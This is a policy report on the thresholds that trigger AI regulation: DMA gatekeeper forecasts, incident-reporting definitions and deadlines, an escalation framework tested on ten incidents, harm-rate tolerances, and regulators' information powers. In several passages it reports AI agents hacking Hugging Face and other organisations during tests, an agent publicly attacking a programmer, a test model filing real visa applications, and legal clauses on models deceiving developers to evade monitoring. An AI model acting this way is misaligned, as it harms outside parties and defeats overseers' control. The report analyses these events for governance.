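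The Digital Markets Act (DMA) may also apply to AI providers through its coverage of search engines. The Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act is a helpful precedent, though the DMA takes its definition of a search engine from a different regulation.

The European Commission argued for leaving the law unchanged mostly because evidence of its effects was still limited. The first gatekeepers had been subject to the duties only since March 2024, and the Commission's *DMA Review* argues that the full impact of many of these duties will take longer to appear. The Commission could also point to its actions under the existing law. In January 2026 it opened two proceedings on how Google should comply, and in July it ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open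 Android under Digital Markets Act*).

The Commission can also act on a forecast under general competition law when the DMA doesn't cover the conduct. After Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and then charged them fees, the Commission ordered it to restore the earlier terms for up to three years while the investigation continued. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes the order's purpose as preventing serious and irreparable harm to the market for AI assistants.

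Critics thought the review repeated the late action that the DMA was supposed to end. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, called the review a missed opportunity. The institute wanted the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants as virtual assistants immediately, and to investigate whether foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on, need their own category. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, also called on the Commission to address AI and cloud services.

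ICLE, a research centre sceptical of regulation, makes a different criticism in *The DMA’s AI Dilemma*. It argues that the DMA may age quickly because AI assistants are changing how people search and shop. But it agrees with the critics that the law doesn't clearly reach new companies that offer only AI.

The Commission's argument is a reasonable defence of not rewriting the whole law after two years. It is a much less convincing reason to leave the emerging-gatekeeper rule unused, because the Commission can use that rule without amending the law. The rule must attach to a core platform service, though, so the virtual assistant question is now the main obstacle. The charge that the Commission is acting late is weaker for AI features inside Google's or Microsoft's regulated products, where duties already apply.

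Adding a category later would also take a long time. If the Commission opened the necessary investigation in January 2027, its report would be due by July 2028. The DMA took 23 months to go from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, a new category would exist in about June 2030, and the Commission would still have to designate companies under it.

### Strategic market status in the UK

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to make a forecast before it can give a large company "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, as well as a position of strategic significance. To judge the market power, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and consider what it can foresee happening if it does not give the company that status.

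Under the DMA, a company that doesn't yet have an entrenched position can still meet that requirement if it is predicted to gain one. In the UK, the company must already have market power, and the regulator forecasts whether that power will last. A company can therefore defend itself by arguing that its power will soon fade, for instance because chatbots will take away its search users.

The CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025 despite the growth of AI rivals. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, in which Google answers a search with generated text. The CMA's forecast looked five years ahead, but the designation left out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. The status lasts five years, and the CMA imposes specific requirements through separate decisions, so it can add duties as the evidence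 changes.

### Anthropic's "observed or expected" threshold

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar trigger in its safety policy. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI progress, applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

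Because the threshold uses the word "expected", the company can act before it knows why its models are improving faster. The cause could be AI assistance, more computing power or better staff, and separating these is difficult and takes time. If the threshold required proof of the cause, it might not be met until after several more generations of models.

The drawback is that Anthropic writes the threshold, makes the forecast and can change the policy. An outside evaluator, METR, had assessed the company's pace a few days earlier, but Anthropic made the declaration itself. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences could lower its forecast. The filing offers some protection, because a company that misleads investors in one risks being sued.

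### Wrong predictions, lawsuits and discretion

How sure a regulator should be before acting depends on what the trigger sets off. Suppose a service will cross the threshold with probability p, the duty imposes a burden of c, and applying it late rather than early causes extra harm of h if the service crosses. Acting now imposes the burden c whether or not the service crosses. Waiting has an expected loss of p(c + h), because the burden and the extra harm arise only if the service crosses. Acting now is therefore better when p is greater than c/(c + h).

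If h is 20, a notice that costs 1 is worthwhile when the probability is above about 5%, while an audit that costs 20 is worthwhile only when it is above 50%. This supports the AI Act's choice to let a forecast trigger only a notice, and the DMA's choice to limit the early duties.

Forecasts of growth will often be wrong because few small services become very large. Imagine 1,000 services, of which 50 will eventually cross a threshold. A good forecasting method flags 40 of those 50, but also 95 (10%) of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged services, or about 30%, will cross. That accuracy justifies the notice but not the audit. If 200 of the 1,000 were going to cross, two-thirds of the services flagged by the same method would cross, which would justify both duties.

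Measured thresholds also produce mistakes. By April 2026, companies had asked the Commission 15 times to set aside the DMA's presumption. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. Gmail and Outlook.com, for example, had enough users to meet the threshold but were not important gateways for businesses, partly because email runs on open standards.

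A designation based on a forecast is harder to defend in court than one based on a count. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, objected to its designation by arguing that it was a challenger, not a gatekeeper, an argument that prompted van den Boom's *Incumbent or Challenger?* (2024). The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission in July 2024, but ByteDance's appeal was still pending in April 2026, more than two and a half years after the designation. ByteDance had met the thresholds, so it had to disprove a presumption. With an emerging gatekeeper, the Commission would have no complete presumption to rely on and would have to prove its prediction. The company would also have a stronger version of ByteDance's argument, since an emerging gatekeeper is by definition still a challenger. This may be one reason the Commission has never used the emerging-gatekeeper rule.

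The Commission's discretion is a further reason. It must check at least once a year whether new companies qualify as gatekeepers, but it can decide to keep watching without missing a deadline. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether it is being cautious or yielding to political pressure. The Open Markets Institute cites reports that the Commission was delaying decisions under the DMA for fear of American retaliation, and Kirkwood mentions similar rumours.

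A law could remove most of this discretion by specifying a formula for the forecast. For example, it could require a notice whenever the trend in a service's last two user counts would take it past the threshold within 12 months. OpenAI's first two published figures for ChatGPT search would have met this condition in April 2025, six months before it reported a number above the Digital Services Act's threshold. Such a rule cannot work until a service has two counts, and it would flag many services whose growth was about to stall, so it suits light duties best.

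A forecast that a company will become entrenched can also look wrong because early duties worked and kept the market open. The company's lawyers can then argue that the duties were unnecessary. The Commission would face this problem when it reviewed an emerging gatekeeper's status. Records of how people used what the duties allowed would help it judge the argument. If millions of users had moved their saved conversations to a rival, the duty to let them do so had probably helped to keep the market open.

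## A test of incident triggers against ten cases

An incident trigger creates a duty to report or investigate when a company learns that its AI has injured people or done other serious damage. It is based on actual harm, whereas forecasts, user counts and compute figures are proxies for harm.

### What companies must report

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which lists its definitions, sets a low bar for a "serious incident". An incident qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

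Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report these incidents to national authorities. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the Commission's AI Office instead. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for its signatories.

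California's definition is narrower. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes a death or injury;
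- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York adopted the same definition. An earlier version of New York's law used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

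| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

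All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, or of its model's part in it, so a company that doesn't look may never have to report. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check media reports, police reports and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems. In California, members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and its yearly anonymised summaries don't begin until January 2027.

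### Eight questions for each incident

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, set out to decide when an incident in one country should bring in others. They reviewed the EU and California rules alongside incident rules from fields such as finance, nuclear safety and public health. From 27 possible criteria they kept eight, which an assessor works through in order:

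1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it out of scope, as military uses may be?
3. Does it belong to a short list of emergencies, such as stolen model weights or a system that has escaped its developer's control? If so, it escalates immediately, before anyone confirms harm.
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents that assessors should judge together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and does the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
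6. Could it spread across borders in a way that takes several countries to contain?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss, meaning that serious harm almost happened, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries?

An incident can lead to escalation, to an alert that shares information or offers support, or to no international action. The team applied the questions to ten documented incidents. They also varied details such as how many countries an incident affected or whether the developer's data was available, to see what would change the result.

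| Incident | Result | What made it a useful case |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | A bounded event with a traceable AI role |
| Users made sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Thousands of separate, smaller harms |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Researchers found the flaw before much harm occurred |
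| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | No single event |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Nobody identified the operator or the model |
| Police disrupted an alleged terrorist plot | Discard | Nobody confirmed that AI played a part |
| A military used AI in its operations | Discard | Out of scope, despite very severe alleged harm |
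| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have given a warning but did not cause the harm |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with generative AI | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |
| A Russian network planted propaganda for chatbots to learn from | Escalate | Contaminated training data at several developers |

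The framework worked best on bounded events such as the espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in its own systems. The near-miss question helped in the Moltbook case, where security researchers reached about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. The incident rated low on a scale based only on actual damage because the researchers disclosed the flaw responsibly.

The school shooting case shows how much the result depends on the framework's purpose. Discarding it is reasonable because other countries could have done little about it, but a national regulator would still want to know that a company's monitoring had flagged a dangerous user and that, allegedly, nobody had told the police.

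### Where the rules could miss harm

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the laws and identified four design faults. One is a requirement for confirmed harm. A developer can often tell that someone has copied its weights, but not what the thief does with them. People who later see the damage may not know about the theft. In California, the theft becomes reportable only once someone has died or been hurt, by which time it may be too late to contain the stolen copies.

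The reporting duty is even narrower than the study suggests. The study cites a definition that California's Labor Code uses for whistleblower protections. In the text on FindLaw, that definition also covers theft that leads to property damage. The definition used for developers' reporting duty leaves out property damage.

EU rules for the largest models are better on this point because the Code's five-day deadline covers the theft of model weights even if nobody has yet misused them. California's clause on deceptive models also requires no injury. Gomez and colleagues would extend this approach to other emergencies on their list, including expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons. The drawback is more reports about events that turn out to be harmless. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a high volume of alerts already burdens the people who have to check them.

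Regulators can miss a pattern when rules treat each incident separately. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations. The deaths would not be counted together under California's test for catastrophic risk, because the casualties must come from a single incident. In the EU, each death could be reportable on its own, but an official who read the reports separately might not notice that the deaths had a common cause.

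Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that happen within a set period and share a cause, such as the same model, the same behaviour in different models, or the same attacker. The EU rules already do some of this. A "widespread infringement" under Article 73 can be one operator's unlawful practice in at least three member states, though the article covers only high-risk systems. The Code asks companies to include related patterns and near misses in their reports. But these rules mostly concern a single company. If five companies each have 12 similar cases, someone has to combine their records to find all 60. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many.

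Even the companies' combined data would not have revealed the Russian influence campaign, according to Gomez and colleagues. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered it, and no developer's systems had shown any sign of it.

Another fault is a threshold that nobody can test before the reporting deadline. A company has 15 days to report a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", but lawyers may argue for much longer about whether a breach occurred. The study recommends agreeing on measurable proxies in advance. For example, a regulator could require a report whenever a hiring system's pass rates for two groups differed by more than a set amount.

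The deepfake and psychological harm cases both scored level 3 in several categories of the study's severity scale but did not reach level 4 in any. The scale has no rule for combining categories and no adjustment for child victims. The team nevertheless reports that the deepfake case satisfied the severity question once they assessed the harm in aggregate. That assessment seems to have required judgment beyond what the scale provides.

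### Standing conditions

The remaining fault is applying rules written for events to a standing condition, which is a continuing and widely spread harm with no single event to report. An incident report under the Code is supposed to include the incident's start and end dates and the chain of events behind it. A company may be unable to give either for a problem that affects a small share of users every week.

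In the study's main example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that this is 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. At the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, the same rate would be 840,000.

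Gomez and colleagues say their figure of roughly 500,000 people includes users with suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counted those users separately. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people appear in both figures, so adding the two would overstate the total.

These figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur without chatbots, and someone already in crisis may turn to ChatGPT for help. Determining whether AI caused each person's distress isn't feasible at this scale. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking instead whether a particular pattern of interaction produces harm at a different rate from a baseline.

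### Setting a tolerated rate of harm

Their remedy adapts the "impact tolerances" that British regulators require banks to set, meaning the most disruption to an important service that they could accept. For AI, the authority would agree on categories of harm, have companies measure them continuously, and set a tolerated level for each. A company would have to report when a measure spiked, rose for a sustained period or crossed a fixed limit. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that somebody must define both the acceptable baseline and the rate or size of change that calls for action.

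Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and that, in a normal week, 50 in every 100,000 (50,000 people) show signs of a crisis. The company must report if the rate is more than 20% above this baseline (above 60 per 100,000) in any week, or more than 10% above it (above 55 per 100,000) for four weeks in a row.

| Week after a model update | Cases per 100,000 users | Above 60? | Weeks in a row above 55 |
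|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 57 | No | 2 |
| 4 | 58 | No | 3 |
| 5 | 57 | No | 4, so the company reports |

No week would have looked alarming on its own. By the fifth week, the company has recorded 30,000 more weekly cases than the baseline predicts, though some people may be counted in more than one week. A rule triggered only by a single dramatic event might never have applied.

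The same rule would not account for growth in the number of users. If that number doubled and the rate stayed at 50, then 100,000 people a week would show signs of a crisis without triggering a report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure and harm separately, because otherwise a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one. A regulator would need both the rate and the total, because a rising total may justify more help for users even when a constant rate suggests that the product has not become more dangerous.

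A slow rise could also go undetected. If the regulator recalculated the baseline every month from the previous three months, a rate that grew by 1% a month would never exceed either limit, even though it would be 43% higher after three years. Keeping the original baseline as a fixed reference would prevent this.

Small services, by contrast, would have too many false alarms. A service with 100,000 users would average 50 cases a week, and chance alone would push the number above 60 in about 7% of weeks, or nearly four times a year. With 100 million users, chance typically moves the weekly total by only about half a percent, so the limits should depend on the size of the service.

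Measurement may be the hardest part. OpenAI warns that its detection produces false positives and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If 500 in every million users are in crisis, and a detector finds 400 of them but also flags 300 people who are well, the reported rate is 0.07%. If a new version still finds the 400 but flags 600 people who are well, the rate rises to 0.10% even though nobody's health has changed. A company could also lower its rate by making the detector less sensitive, so an auditor would have to run both versions on the same conversations.

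A tolerance might work better if it applied to the chatbot's answers, which the company controls, rather than the state of its users. OpenAI already tracks this, and estimated that an update cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health. But the clinicians who graded answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even this measure would need wide margins.

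Setting the baseline also means choosing how much harm to accept. If the authority adopts last year's rate, it treats last year's harm as normal. Gomez and colleagues point out that without a baseline from the authority, each developer will in effect choose its own.

### What ten cases can establish

Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents partly to explore difficult cases, so the five escalations out of ten can't be used to estimate how often real incidents deserve escalation. The two Russian cases also overlap, because both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

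They were also testing a framework they had designed themselves. No independent panel decided beforehand which incidents deserved escalation, so the study cannot give an error rate. The team did not measure how often the laws miss incidents. They compared the legal texts with their own criteria, so the four faults are well-argued predictions about the laws rather than observed failures.

For a regulator, the test's most important limitation is that it did not measure false alarms. All ten cases were notable enough to attract public attention. A rule that escalated everything would have caught all five cases that the framework escalated, but it would be useless in an office that received thousands of reports. A better test would mix serious incidents with a large sample of ordinary complaints and have several teams classify them independently.

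Other recent work tests parts of the reporting process but not the legal triggers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of operational incidents. Psychological effects spread across many users are probably harder to detect automatically than a failing cloud service, so a trigger that relied only on companies' monitoring software would miss many incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can stop companies from keeping logs or sharing them with outside investigators.

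Gomez and colleagues found gaps in the data for nearly all ten incidents. The information most often missing was developers' conversation logs, records of training data and internal safety assessments. In the Moltbook case, the platform's operator held the relevant records, so a power to require information only from model developers would not have covered them.

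## Monitoring under general legal powers, without a trigger

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the EU's AI Office still questioned OpenAI, because both have powers to demand information regardless of how much damage an incident did.

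Authorities in several countries have such powers, or carry out similar reviews without them. They differ in whom they can ask and what they must suspect first:

| Power | Who can be asked | Grounds needed | What the authority can do with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study order | Companies in most industries | No suspicion of wrongdoing | Publish findings, open an investigation |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Anyone who may hold relevant evidence | A possible breach of a law the FTC enforces | Sue or settle |
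| AI Act information request | Providers of general-purpose models | A need to assess compliance | Evaluate the model, require changes, fine the provider |
| EU sector inquiry | Companies in the sector | Signs of restricted competition | Publish a report, open cases |
| EU data protection order | Organisations that handle personal data | The authority's duty to enforce privacy law | Restrict or ban the use of data, fine the company |
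| UK review of foundation models | Anyone willing to answer | None | Publish findings, open a formal case |
| Japan's AI law | Businesses, which must cooperate | Harm to people's rights or interests | Give guidance, publicise the case |

### FTC studies and subpoenas

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business and practices. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the order. The agency can publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and other confidential commercial information.

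In September 2025, the FTC used this power on seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. One of its commissioners had already called for a study of how companion bots affect children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they enforce age limits.

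The FTC could issue its study orders without knowing how many people used these chatbots. Unlike the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, it also didn't have to decide what kind of service they were. Study orders also suit ongoing problems, since a company can explain how it measures harm across all its users without pointing to a single incident.

The FTC had a practical reason to stop at seven companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must hold two rounds of public comment, of 60 and 30 days, and get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions within a year. The FTC therefore tends to keep its studies small. It sent orders to nine companies in 2020 to study social media and to five in 2024 to study AI partnerships. Approval to question about 40 companies on patent litigation took 11 months, from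 September 2013 to August 2014. With nine orders, the FTC can question every leading American AI developer, but not the many smaller firms that build chatbots on their models.

Studies also take a long time. The one on AI partnerships took just under a year. It described how Microsoft, Amazon and Google gained rights to revenue from OpenAI or Anthropic in return for their investments, while the developers committed to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. It contained no allegations of lawbreaking. The social media study took nearly four years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through. The FTC gave no publication date when it announced its study of companion chatbots.

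The FTC's 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI is an investigation of possible violations, not a study. On 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Twelve days after sending the demands, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

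Because the Paperwork Reduction Act exempts investigations of specific companies, the FTC can send these demands to any number of companies. But it must describe the conduct it is investigating, which must fall under consumer protection law's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. An AI agent that hacks another company during a test doesn't obviously harm the developer's customers. The FTC may find it easier to argue that a company misled customers about its safeguards, which would explain why it asked for marketing materials.

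Even a successful case would have limited immediate effect. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order that binds the company for years and exposes it to fines for later violations.

### Information requests under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office.

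The AI Office can question a provider whose model is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the model must be a general-purpose one. The Commission's guidelines treat training compute of more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, images or video. The power covers only companies that provide models, whereas the FTC could question Snap, whose chatbot has run on other companies' models.

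The AI Office can begin with an informal dialogue, then send a formal request that states its purpose and sets a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, through an API or by examining the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to withdraw the model from the market. The European Commission describes technical dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the office had been holding them for about a year when its formal powers began.

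The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The FTC would have needed approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to that many companies in a study. The AI Office could question providers whether or not their models met the compute threshold, but it sent additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk.

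The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. In November the Commission asked for more details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

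As of 6 December, four months after its powers began, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, the Commission's spokesman had said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission had not yet taken any of these steps against the two companies.

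*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, while several of the incidents involved unreleased models. If a company won on that argument, the AI Office's powers would begin too late to cover accidents in testing.

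Staffing may constrain the AI Office more than the law does. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The office has more than 30 companies to question, so that is little more than one safety specialist per company. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. An information request alone gives the regulator only the company's version. An open letter that Pour Demain co-signed urged the EU to develop its own means of checking companies' claims about compute and test results.

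The Act also allows people outside the Commission to prompt an inquiry. Its scientific panel of independent experts can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give reasons. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission can use its powers to investigate. If the panel needs data for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it from a provider.

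An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it makes inaction harder to justify because experts have put a specific concern in writing. An alert could be especially useful for a popular model trained with little compute.

### Competition inquiries and reviews

Competition authorities can study a whole market before they accuse any company. In the EU, the Commission can open a sector inquiry if prices, trade patterns or other circumstances suggest that something may be restricting competition. It can then demand information from companies throughout the sector and fine those that supply false answers. But to impose new duties, it has to open a separate case against a particular company or ask legislators to change the law.

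An earlier inquiry into connected consumer devices, including voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, shows how this can work. The Commission opened it in July 2020, gathered information from more than 200 companies and published its final report 18 months later. Legislators were then negotiating the Digital Markets Act, and the final law included virtual assistants among its core platform services. The inquiry was one of several influences on that decision. It gave legislators evidence about a young market before any company had reached the law's thresholds.

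The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a lighter approach to AI. In May 2023 it opened a review of foundation models under its general duty to keep markets under review. Companies could choose whether to answer its questions. The CMA could have opened a market study instead, which would have let it compel answers and required it to report within 12 months.

The voluntary review produced its first report in September 2023, after only four and a half months. The report proposed principles for a competitive market, such as access to computing power and a choice of models. In an April 2024 update, the CMA identified more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few large technology companies to AI developers, and warned that these could strengthen the companies' existing market power.

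The CMA then examined several of these partnerships under merger law but blocked none. It found it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low. In March 2025, after a 15-month inquiry, it found that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. The CMA could study the market without meeting a threshold, but it could not intervene in a partnership unless the partnership met the legal tests for a merger.

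### Italy's orders on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted faster than any of these regulators. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a national authority can demand information from an organisation that handles personal data and order it to stop using the data during an investigation, regardless of how many users it has.

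On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing data about people in Italy. It cited a lack of information for users, the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data, ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. In April, the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a way to object to training on personal data and an age confirmation step.

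The order therefore changed the product within a month, but the full investigation took much longer. The Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, nearly 21 months after the order, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

The DeepSeek order came even faster. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese developer what personal data it collected, where the data came from, what it used the data for and whether it stored the data in China. It gave the company 20 days to reply. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante considered this wholly inadequate and, on 30 January, two days after its request, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

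The Garante also acted quickly against DeepSeek, but it had less influence there than it had over OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market and was willing to change its product, while DeepSeek denied that the regulator had any authority over it. DeepSeek had also released its model's files, so a ban on the company's data processing did little to stop people in Italy from running the model on their own computers or using it through another company.

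The power is also limited in scope. The Garante could act on age checks and the use of personal data, but it would have had more difficulty acting against a model that gave dangerous advice while complying with privacy law. Companies can also change which authority supervises them through where they establish their main EU base. The authority in that country takes the lead on the company's cross-border activities, and others can normally act alone only in urgent cases and for up to three months. After OpenAI established itself in Ireland in 2024, the Garante passed its file to the Irish authority.

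### Japan's law and US executive orders

Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, directs the government to study how AI develops and to analyse cases in which improper use harms people's rights or interests. The government can then give companies guidance and advice, and publicise what it finds. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no penalty for refusing.

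This can work if a company values its reputation or wants government contracts. Officials can also raise a problem early, without proving a violation. But a company that expects the truth to damage it has little reason to answer fully. Japan can still use its criminal, privacy and copyright laws against harmful conduct, so the AI law mainly adds a way to learn about problems.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect the model from theft. This was a compute trigger, but it mostly imposed duties to provide information. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, an old law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence.

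The government began collecting reports in early 2024. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reporting system had lasted less than 15 months, and ending it required neither a vote in Congress nor a court ruling that the order was unlawful. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a president could issue a similar order, but the government lost the continuous record it would have needed to see how training was changing.

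In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to immediately report and remedy incidents like one Anthropic had disclosed, in which a model it was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website when a practice form failed to load. The Force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

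Days later, the task force put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding at the end of November how, when and what to report. No statute clearly requires reports, so the administration depends largely on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

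### Arbitrary action or none

Critics of monitoring without a trigger can object that officials may pick companies for political reasons, or may never act. Both concerns have some support in the record.

Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC's demands for testimony appeared to confirm this. The FTC's chairman also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which makes it harder to tell an independent investigation from a campaign by the administration. But the FTC had evidence to justify its choice, because models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had been involved in serious incidents. The agency also said it had demanded testimony from people at other AI companies and would send demands to more organisations.

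Officials also tend to question the companies they already know about. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself. A competitor that didn't look for such incidents, or kept quiet about them, would attract less attention. If disclosure often leads to a 50-page subpoena, companies have a reason to disclose less. A statutory trigger that requires every large developer to report the same kinds of incident reduces this disadvantage for honest companies.

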